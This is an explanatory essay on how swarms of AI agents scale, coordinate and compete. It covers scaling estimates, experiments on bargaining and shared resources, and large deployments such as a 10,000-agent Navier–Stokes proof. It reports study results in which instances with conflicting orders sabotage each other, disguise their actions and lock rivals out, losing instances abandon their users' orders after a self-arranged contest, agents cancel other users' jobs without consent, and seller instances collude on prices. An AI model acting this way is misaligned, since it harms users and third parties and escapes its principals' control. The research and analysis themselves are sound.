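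These messages take up context that an instance could use for its own work. Similarly, reports from 200,000 copies would overload the central model in Patel's firm. A large swarm therefore needs a way to send each report only to the instances that need it.

### How much another instance adds

In his essay *Swarm Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 475*). Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they work in parallel, they could in theory finish in about half the time.

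Under Ord's rule, n agents that use t tokens each do about as well as one agent that uses n^λ × t tokens. If λ were 1, ten agents would do as well as one agent with ten times the tokens, and splitting the work would lose nothing. Ord estimates λ at 0.48 to 0.68, the range that Imas and colleagues cite for the coordination of present models. A value of 0.5 fits the swarm of four, because the square root of 4 is 2.

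| Agents | How many times faster than one agent | Total tokens, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 to 2.6 | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| 10 | 3.0 to 4.8 | 2.1 to 3.3 times |
| 100 | 9 to 23 | 4.4 to 11 times |
| 1,000 | 28 to 110 | 9 to 36 times |

The figures for the larger swarms in the table are extrapolations, and λ might change with swarm size. If the formula holds, a job that takes one agent 100 hours and $500 of computing would take 100 agents between 4 and 11 hours and cost between $2,200 and $5,500. The time saved is worth the extra money to a company whose website is down, but not to one that can wait until next week.

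Imas and colleagues point out that Ord's estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is the main reason to use a swarm. Ord had hoped for a lower λ because it would have reduced the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

*Agensh* (2026) tested much larger swarms. The instances had to reproduce existing programs, and their score was the share of tests the new version passed. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, a single agent reached 33.9% in six hours. A swarm of 128 reached 50.9% and a swarm of 1,024 reached 55.1%, so the last 896 agents added only about four points. The remaining tests may have been the hardest, so four points could represent a lot of work.

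The speed gains were easier to see. The swarm of 128 had passed 30% of the pandoc tests by the half-hour checkpoint, while a swarm of 32 took an hour and a swarm of 8 took an hour and a half. Going from 8 agents to 128 cut the time to a third but raised total agent time from 12 hours to 64. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, close to Ord's range, though the estimate is rough because the checkpoints were half an hour apart.

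The gains from adding agents levelled off even sooner in a scientific search. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), agents searched for better versions of an exotic electronic state of matter. Swarms beat isolated agents that had the same brief, quota and tools, partly because swarm members combined and extended each other's findings. On one of two problems, the best score rose from 7.1 with 5 agents to 10.6 with 18, but only to 10.8 with 48. On the other problem, 5 agents did as well as 48. Results also varied a good deal between campaigns, and a separate one with 18 agents on the first problem reached only 4.4.

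*AIRA_2* (2026) also found diminishing returns for AI research agents, using one to eight helpers for up to 72 hours. It fitted a formula for choosing between more helpers and more time. The formula may be useful for planning a run with six helpers, but it is not evidence that a million would solve everything, because it assumes that performance approaches 100% as either the number of helpers or the time grows without limit.

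If computing is the only concern, a single agent is often the better choice. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a study that compared one agent with five kinds of team on multi-step reasoning problems. With equal computing, the single agent almost always did at least as well. The models are now old (the best known was Gemini 2.5 Pro), but the result agrees with Ord's. According to the study, a single agent's advantage depends on handling a long context perfectly, which models don't do.

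### Tasks that gain from more instances

A job is easier to share when its steps don't depend on each other. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates this by representing a task as a network in which a step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. Suppose a job has 100 steps of one hour each. If all the steps are independent, 100 instances can finish in an hour. If the longest chain of dependent steps has 20 steps, the job takes at least 20 hours, however many instances work on it. If every step depends on the one before, the job takes 100 hours because only one instance can work at a time.

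Adding instances to a job whose steps must be done in order can make the result worse. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises a comparison of 180 combinations of models, team structures and tasks, which Kim and colleagues first published in 2025. Teams did much better than single agents on work that splits into parallel parts, and worse on sequential work. According to Imas and colleagues, the loss on sequential planning was 39 to 70%. Each handover uses tokens and can leave out something the next instance needs. Mistakes also spread when nobody checks them, and independent agents amplified them up to 17 times.

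The 2025 study also found that extra agents stopped helping, or did harm, once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task set by itself. This may be because a team has less to gain and more to lose when a single agent already does well. If one agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, a team can gain at most the other 20%, while every handover risks failure on some of the 80%.

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* covers 260 combinations and finds that the threshold correctly predicted, in 94% of further cases on two programming tests, whether a team would help. It presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a set-up, not a universal law. The pandoc result fits the rule, since a single agent passed only 34% of the tests and a swarm did much better. The tasks worth giving to a swarm should therefore become harder as models improve.

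Search is a good task for a swarm because extra agents help even when they never communicate. If each of 16 agents independently has a 10% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. Messages between them can add at most another 19 percentage points, by preventing repeated work or pointing agents towards a promising area. *s$^3$* distinguishes search from pooling information, where extra agents help only if they report what they know.

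Older failure rates are a poor guide to what swarms can do now. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information in handovers or checked results badly. In the game test, Sonnet 4.6 still had similar trouble merging its work, but Sonnet 5 mostly did not. Limits that come from the task itself will last longer, because even a better model cannot start a step before the information needed for it exists.

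### Training instances to cooperate

Most developers at first told their agents exactly how to divide the work. Anthropic's research assistant, for example, had one type of agent for searching and another for citations, and its instructions set how many agents to start. The assistant beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own research test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that such arrangements would not last and that developers would train models to decide how many instances to start, how to split a task and how to settle conflicts.

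Developments since then have mostly gone that way. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) admits that, as a management researcher, he wrongly expected people to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies. He found that AI can learn to organise work too.

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) trained three agents to cooperate without a central controller on goals such as making an iron pickaxe, then added up to three more copies of each. The larger groups made use of the extra agents and coped better when some were missing. When each agent had a 90% chance of dropping out, groups of 12 earned an average reward of about 33, compared with 19 for groups of three. This is partly because larger groups are more likely to have any agents left. If agents drop out independently, at least one remains 72% of the time in a group of 12, compared with 27%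 in a group of three.

Training doesn't always produce cooperation. Imas and colleagues cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said in September 2026 that agents in training easily settle into working independently. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview also tended to work independently when they built games.

Agents could easily get stuck there. Suppose an agent earns 5 points by working alone. If it shares a task, it earns 8 when its partner does its part well and 2 when the partner doesn't. Sharing earns more on average only if the partner does its part well more than half the time. Early in training neither partner does, so both learn to work alone and don't get the practice that would make them reliable.

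Training in small groups may also teach habits that fail in large ones. *s$^3$* trained its agents in groups of four and tested them in groups of up to sixteen, still far fewer than a thousand. An agent trained only with its own copies also gets no practice working with agents from other developers. Epoch AI expects those other agents to make the future of such systems much harder to predict, because they may have competing interests.

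## Experiments on bargaining, shared resources and conflicting orders

Two instances of one model may have to bargain with each other, for example when a landlord and a tenant both use Claude to negotiate a lease. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, which models people who send agents to deal with each other, distinguishes control problems from cooperation problems. A control problem is a principal–agent problem between a user and their own agent. A cooperation problem occurs when the agents work badly together, which can happen even if each serves its user faithfully. Training the two instances to be more obedient wouldn't settle the lease, because the landlord would still want a higher rent than the tenant.

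### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving a group of users. Either one agent, the coordinator, handles everyone's requests, or each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. The study covers five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, each with something too scarce to satisfy everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order.

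| Setting | What the users share | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing | A token budget | Share of the best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release | One or two testing machines | Share of the best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
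| Group orders | A food budget or the cost of a trip | Orders that respect one user's special request | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% |

In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs that would use 288 million tokens, but their budget for the night is 100 million. Nadia needs 40 test results for Monday's launch review. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks, and he tells his agent to drop as many as it needs to. Rosa's two-stage job can wait until Friday. A sensible plan would run all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, which takes 99 million tokens.

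All the jobs start automatically, and together they use about 320,000 tokens a minute. The budget lasts a little over five hours at that rate, but the work needs 15. If the agents let everything run, the budget runs out with the work about a third done and no job finished. Someone has to cancel jobs early, but in large teams few agents did anything. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took some action during the night, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%.

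The system let any agent cancel anyone's job. According to an AI judge, Opus 5 agents never did this without the owner's consent, while the GPT and Qwen agents did so about four to seven times a night. Paliskara and colleagues did not check the judge's verdicts against human ones. Nights with such interference usually produced more value for the group than other nights in the same scenario, though that might not matter to a user whose job was cancelled.

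Adding a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, helped teams of every size, even when the leader could only give advice. Leaders told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. That comparison favors the leaders, because they were warned against giving everyone an equal share, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

A leader without clear priorities can make a team do worse. In the hardest software scenario, four users each want a fix in the next release, but the single testing machine doesn't have time for all four. Teams achieved 65% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. Adding a leader with no guidance cut these figures to 38% and 44%. When everyone knew the release manager's order of priority and the leader began by dropping the lowest-priority fix, the teams reached 95% and 96%. Opus 5 agents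 did just as well with the priority order and no leader. These last arrangements had only about five runs each, but the results suggest that shared priorities help more than a leader does. This may also be why appointing a chief executive did so little for the swarms that built games.

In the clinic, an agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone's routine appointment. Agents often avoided this. Opus 5 agents tended to book the urgent patient for a later day, while Sonnet 5 agents offered alternatives such as a place on a waiting list. Missing information usually did not explain Opus 5's failures. In 80% of its failures with patients whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts. Three extra instructions, above all a rule against offering urgent patients anything other than a same-day visit, raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet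 5. These rates were well above those of the coordinators, which did not have the extra instructions.

Group orders failed because requests often reached the agent too late. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking his colleagues not to spend their shared $92 on the special gluten-free dishes for him, because two side dishes are enough. Such requests were nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order. But messages arrive only when the recipient finishes its current turn, and the agent had the request in its context before paying in just 47 to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Letting only a leader pay made no difference, but blocking payment until the agent had read its messages helped. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with this block, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged.

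Written rules helped less than the block's results might suggest. One rule told agents not to change another person's food order without a message from that person's agent. With rules like this in their instructions, the Claude teams respected the special request more often (58% of the time for Opus 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5). But they still made over 90% of their harmful changes to other people's items before receiving any such message.

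These results don't show how much of the loss comes from agents serving different people. The coordinator is loyal to the whole group, but it also has every message in one context, which helps even when everyone wants the same thing. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent did better than a team whose members all served the same user, at every level of ability measured.

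A person might still prefer a separate agent. The sensible plan for the four researchers gives Omar and Rosa nothing. They had offered to give way, and all the simulated users described their needs honestly. But real users might exaggerate, and a coordinator would have trouble telling whose deadline was real. Each user could then gain from an agent that argues only for them, even if the group is worse off once everyone has one.

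### Three instances with incompatible orders

The scenarios in *Worse Together* leave room for compromise, but Anthropic tested a setup that leaves hardly any. It started three instances of one model and told each to rewrite the same program, on the same machine, in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

The instances soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own, and some disguised what they were doing. In fact, each rival was a copy following its own orders, but sharing the same weights didn't stop them from assuming hostility. The runs ended in four ways:

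| Outcome | What happened | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One instance locked the others out | With unsettled runs, the majority for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Passivity | All but one instance gave up | Some runs |
| Truce | All three agreed to stand down or found another solution | 98% of runs for Mythos 5 |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours | Dozens of runs for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

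The 98% counts how runs ended and leaves out earlier conflict. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one instance first won by force, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. The lockout would still matter to a company whose software had stopped working in the meantime. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can use force more quickly.

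In many of the successful runs, the instances cleaned up the damage, explained that their orders conflicted and asked a human to step in. That seems the right response, since only the people who gave the orders can decide which to drop. But in several runs, Mythos 5 instances held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The instance working in Rust, a language known for its speed, expected to win and was careful to propose criteria that would look neutral. The losing instances accepted the result and abandoned their users' orders.

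Those users had never agreed to a contest. An employee who dropped an assignment after losing a bet with a colleague would be held accountable for it. The contest solved the instances' cooperation problem but created a control problem, because the losing instances abandoned their users' instructions without permission.

### Sellers that stop competing

An agreement between copies can also harm people who have no part in it. Anthropic had three to eight instances play a Bertrand game, in which rival sellers set prices for the same product and customers prefer the cheapest. Each instance paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit.

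Suppose four sellers pay 10 per unit, charge 20 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns 250 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 takes all the customers and earns 900 per round until the others follow. Repeated undercutting should push the price down towards 10.

With a private channel, the instances began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings, so an investigator would have found no secret messages.

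Human sellers sometimes collude too, so the test can't show that shared weights were the cause. Showing that would require comparing the copies with sellers that run on different models. But copies can probably guess more easily than strangers which price the others will settle on. Giving them separate owners and profits may therefore not be enough to make them compete, which adds to the concern that one developer could supply the agents for a whole market.

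### Project Deal

Copies bargain against each other in some settings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

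Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Agents with the same weights still haggled with each other. One seller's agent suggested $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. In a market where Haiku represented the seller, the same buyer got the bike for $38.

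Across all the deals, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Moving the better model from the buyer's side to the seller's would therefore raise the price by about $5, a quarter of the mean price of $20. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05.

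Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. A test with 69 people could have missed a modest effect, but the choice of model clearly mattered more. If everybody used copies of the same model, nobody would have a better negotiator than anyone else, and bargaining might become more equal than it is between people.

The agents also knew little about the people they worked for. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The market was unusually safe because the traders were colleagues and Anthropic had promised to carry out the deals, so no agent had to consider whether the other side would keep its word. Outside an office, traders rely on reputation or the courts for that assurance.

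### Choosing against a copy of oneself

Copies that can't rely on a promise may face a prisoner's dilemma. In it, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how many points a player gets.

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the copy does: 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. But if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

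Against a copy, you might reason differently, because an argument that persuades you will probably persuade the copy too. Let p be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as you. The expected points, given each choice, are:

- cooperate: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- defect: 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

If p is the probability that the copy's choice matches yours, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, or when p is above 5/7 (about 71%). When p is 90%, cooperating gives an expected 2.7 and defecting 1.4. When p is 50%, cooperating gives 1.5 and defecting 3.

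This calculation is valid under evidential decision theory, because your choice is evidence about what the copy will do. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your choice matter, and your choice doesn't affect what the copy does. The two choices match because the same weights produce both.

A causal theorist therefore assigns a probability q to the copy cooperating, which stays the same whatever the theorist does. On average, cooperating earns 3q points and defecting earns 5q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, so defecting is always better by 1 + q points.

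A defender of the evidential view can reply that if two copies run exactly the same computation on the same input, one can't cooperate while the other defects. This rules out the outcomes worth 5 and 0, leaving a choice between 3 and 1. The argument is persuasive for exact copies, but instances with different users and contexts are not exact copies. For them, the better choice also depends on what the other instance does when it doesn't mirror you. The calculation above assumes that it does the opposite of what you do. If it always defects in those cases, defecting always gets you 1, and cooperating is better once the chance that it mirrors you exceeds one third.

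*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models handle this choice when given a score for how similar the other player was. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the models always defected at a score of 0% and cooperated more as the score rose, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

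The models that cooperated mostly did so because they expected to gain, and they rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. This makes the cooperation fragile. Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so a false score could lead a model to trust a player that would exploit it.

Kundu and colleagues also found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players. If each of nine copies independently has a 90% chance of making the same choice as a tenth, the chance that all nine do is 39%.

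In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's instances could talk to each other but still defected together, which sharply reduced their rewards. Making similar choices helps only if each player expects the similarity and takes it into account when choosing.

Repetition should have made cooperation easier even for a causal decision theorist, because defecting in one round can cause the other player to retaliate in the next. With the points in the table, two players who always cooperate earn 30 each over ten rounds. A player who always defects against someone who cooperates once and then retaliates earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. But if both players know which round is the last, neither can punish a defection in that round, and copies that think alike may all realise this at the same time. This is only a possible explanation, because Anthropic doesn't give the payoffs or the number of rounds.

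### Shared weights and shared aims

The three instances with incompatible orders had the same weights and worked on the same program, but they fought because each treated its own order as the aim. This is contrary to Patel's assumption that copies inside a firm would have no conflicts with one another. At least in these tests, an instance's aim came mainly from its instructions and its user. An owner who wants a million copies to act as one would have to give them compatible orders, a rule for which order comes first when resources run short, and someone to ask when orders conflict.

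Shared weights do seem to produce similar behaviour, and whether that is good depends on who benefits. Similar behaviour lowered the instances' rewards in the prisoner's dilemma and probably helped the sellers keep prices high. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, copies may cooperate more easily without communicating, including when their users want them to compete.

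## What large deployments have shown

The experiments described so far used at most about a thousand instances, on tasks researchers had designed as tests. Companies have also used groups of instances on much larger problems, and have published enough about three of these runs to show, at least roughly, who divided the work. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to settle a famous question about fluids. Anthropic used about 950 to search DNA databases. One Anthropic researcher had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run.

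| | Navier–Stokes | DNA search | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | About 10,000 in the group that succeeded | About 950 | 16 at a time |
| Time | 88 hours, then 17 to formalise the proof | 21 hours | Two weeks |
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI staff, from a list of famous ones | Anthropic's scientists, at least in broad terms | One researcher |
| Who split it up | Staff between groups, agents within them | The agents, if Anthropic's description is right | Each instance claimed its own tasks |
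| How anyone checked the result | A computer checked every step | No automatic check, and the enzymes' function is still unknown | Automatic tests |
| What people did during the run | Moved agents and passed findings between groups | Gave directions, though how many is in dispute | Improved the tests and assigned special roles |

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to whether, under these equations, the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

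OpenAI's staff chose the problem. On 1 September 2026 they heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the institute's Millennium Prize Problems, and they decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. The agents worked in groups and could message others in their own group. The run went as follows:

1. Staff gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.
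2. Staff also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and proved that these can break down even with no outside force.
3. This convinced the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and write new prompts.
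5. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such prompts found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared the fourth step to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). In Patel's automated firm, a central model absorbs what the copies learn, but here the staff did that job in plain text, with AI help. The staff also decided when to give up on a problem and how many agents to assign to it, as a research director would. Telling the groups to try different approaches was probably wise, because copies of one model often start with the same idea.

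The agents spent most of their time thinking and little of it talking. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 48,000 tokens per message sent. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have sent a message about every 20 minutes on average. For each of them to write to every other agent once would have taken about 100 million messages. Unless many agents read each message, most of them had no direct contact with most of the others.

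OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, so that a computer could check every step. This removes most of the principal–agent problem, because an agent can't pass off a bad proof as a good one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted proved. That is far less work than reading everything 10,000 agents wrote.

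### Where the ideas came from

The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who would prove the Riemann hypothesis with Claude that November. They had used AI models to help them work on related problems for about a year. Late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster released their proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force.

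Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had found out about the pair's progress and adopted their method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He was also concerned that private material from their use of Codex might have played a part, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed their user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

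The two sides' methods overlap. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company's Euler proof used totally different means from the other side's, but Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. OpenAI says the proofs "differ significantly".

Some of the similarity has an innocent explanation, because both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine describes their technique as stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers that together produce a breakdown. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force they needed was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Both AI-assisted teams found ways past this obstacle. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could presumably read the published papers.

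Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question about private data, but the run owed a lot to people either way. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied a strategy that most of their field had not been using. The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof of an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but it helped by persuading OpenAI that such problems might be within reach before the company spent millions of dollars finding out. Copies working by themselves would have needed another reason to pick this problem.

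### How much the other 9,999 agents added

Nine days after the announcement, Patel (2026) interviewed Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems. Brown explained that a group uses computing less efficiently than one agent because no member has the whole context, but that a single agent might have to think for years, longer than anyone wants to wait for an answer. He also said that there isn't very good science on how groups perform at this scale.

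Toby Ord's formula, with his range for λ, gives 10,000 agents a speed between 83 and 525 times that of one. A single agent would therefore have needed roughly ten months to five years to do what the group did in 88 hours. This is only a rough estimate, because Ord based the formula on much smaller swarms and no present model can keep years of work in one context.

Patel estimated that the 130 billion tokens equal 4,000 years of full-time human thought. Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per working day gives about 2,100 years. Both estimates equate a model's token with a person's and don't adjust for agents that repeated each other's work.

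A Chinese report on the interview, 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, quotes Brown as saying that the multi-agent system contributed at most 10% to the Navier–Stokes result, and that the main cause was a very strong general model. Imas and colleagues interpret the remark more broadly, as giving coordination less than 10% of the credit for recent breakthroughs. Brown builds multi-agent systems for a living, so he had no obvious motive to play them down.

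The 10% figure is hard to interpret, though, because the model and the group contributed in different ways. With a weak model, even 10,000 agents would probably have found nothing. A single agent running the strong model might still have found the proof, but on Ord's figures not until some time between 2027 and 2031. Brown may well be right if he meant that coordination had little effect on whether the proof was possible, but it made the proof come much sooner.

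Brown's other remark was that agents in training tend to settle into working separately. But 许 also reports that Brown thinks agents can divide labour, check each other and form a hierarchy by themselves. Both remarks can be true if developers have to train hard to overcome the tendency to work alone. The 10% figure would then describe the systems of 2026 and could rise as training improves.

### A search through DNA databases

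Most sciences lack the reliable automatic checker that mathematics has. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, after about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The DNA around the system contains repeats like those of CRISPR. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists" and that human scientists do all the work in its laboratory.

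Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the search was. He told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic answered that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

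That answer addresses copying but not guidance, and a little guidance can greatly narrow a search. The 950 agents had about 20,000 hours in total. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the databases hold 10,000 potentially interesting gene families. Without a hint, the agents can spend two hours on each family. If a biologist suggests starting with the 100 families closest to known surprises, they can spend 200 hours on each of those. The hint takes one sentence, and a company could fairly call it high-level direction. The agents would still have done nearly all the work, but a person would have made the most important decision. The agents' instructions would show whether they received such a hint, which makes the instructions better evidence than the number of agents.

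Nobody knew in early October what the new enzymes do. They were roughly where CRISPR was in the 1980s, when biologists had seen the repeats but had not found a use for them. Amodei and Wolf disagree about whether a population of copies would have shortened the long wait that followed. If Anthropic published which ideas about the enzymes' function came from Claude and which came from its staff, the case could be a small test of that disagreement.

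### How sixteen instances claimed their tasks

The smallest of the three runs has the most detailed account of how instances divided the work. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes giving 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 one goal, a compiler for the C programming language that could build the Linux operating system's core, or kernel. There was no chief executive and no message board. Each instance repeated the same cycle:

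1. It reads the notes that earlier instances have left and looks for something to do, usually the "next most obvious" problem.
2. It claims the task by writing a small text file, named after the task, into a shared folder.
3. If another instance has just claimed the same task, the system that stores the shared code rejects the second file, and the slower instance has to pick something else.
4. It does the work, merges the other instances' changes with its own, uploads the result and deletes the text file.
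5. A fresh session with an empty context takes its place.

The text file reserves a task for whichever agent claims it first, even if another would do it better. That would be a poor rule for a human team, but little is lost here because fresh copies of one model all have nearly the same comparative advantage. The project's version history records each claim, but a fresh session starts with no memory of these claims and has to rely on the notes to learn where things stand.

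Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the instances wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, although for one of them it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for an early stage of startup. Its compiled code ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

The file system prevented duplicated work only while there were many separate tasks. Early on, the instances had hundreds of independent tests to pass, so each could work on a different one. But building the Linux kernel was a single huge task, and all 16 instances hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. As a result, 16 instances were no more useful than one.

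Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, which he knew to be reliable, and only a random selection with the new compiler. Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and an instance gets 64 of them. If the kernel fails, the fault must involve those 64. The instance can then compile half of them with GCC instead and try again, and after six halvings it has found the faulty file. Another instance, with a different 64 files, will usually be looking for a different bug. This let the instances work separately again until the only faults left involved pairs of files.

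The same model had done badly in Anthropic's game-building test, where large swarms abandoned many of their conflicting changes. Conflicts were also frequent in Carlini's project, but the instances resolved them. The group was smaller, which helps. The instances could also use automatic tests to check whether their changes worked, whereas no test could show whether a game was fun. Carlini had removed the manager, but he still decided what counted as good work, and most of his effort went into these tests and the rest of the environment. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he had to add stricter checks that work must pass before the instances could upload it.

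He also gave some instances special roles. One merged duplicate code, one wrote documentation, one criticised the design as an experienced programmer would, and two worked on speed. *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which some 1,200 test instances instead organised themselves without permission and took on different roles.

### Who sets the priorities

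In all three runs, people decided what was worth doing. The AI companies' own research is a good place to look for signs that this is changing, because AI already writes most of the code there.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how much work the humans did, since a one-line correction may count the same as a day's work. But even light steering can limit how many instances are useful. If a laboratory's engineers can steer 20,000 changes a day and 88% of changes need steering, the laboratory can make at most about 22,700 changes a day. Starting another million instances wouldn't raise that limit, but halving the share of changes that need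 steering would double it.

The company's view may be shifting. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the change was very recent or the two statements refer to different things.

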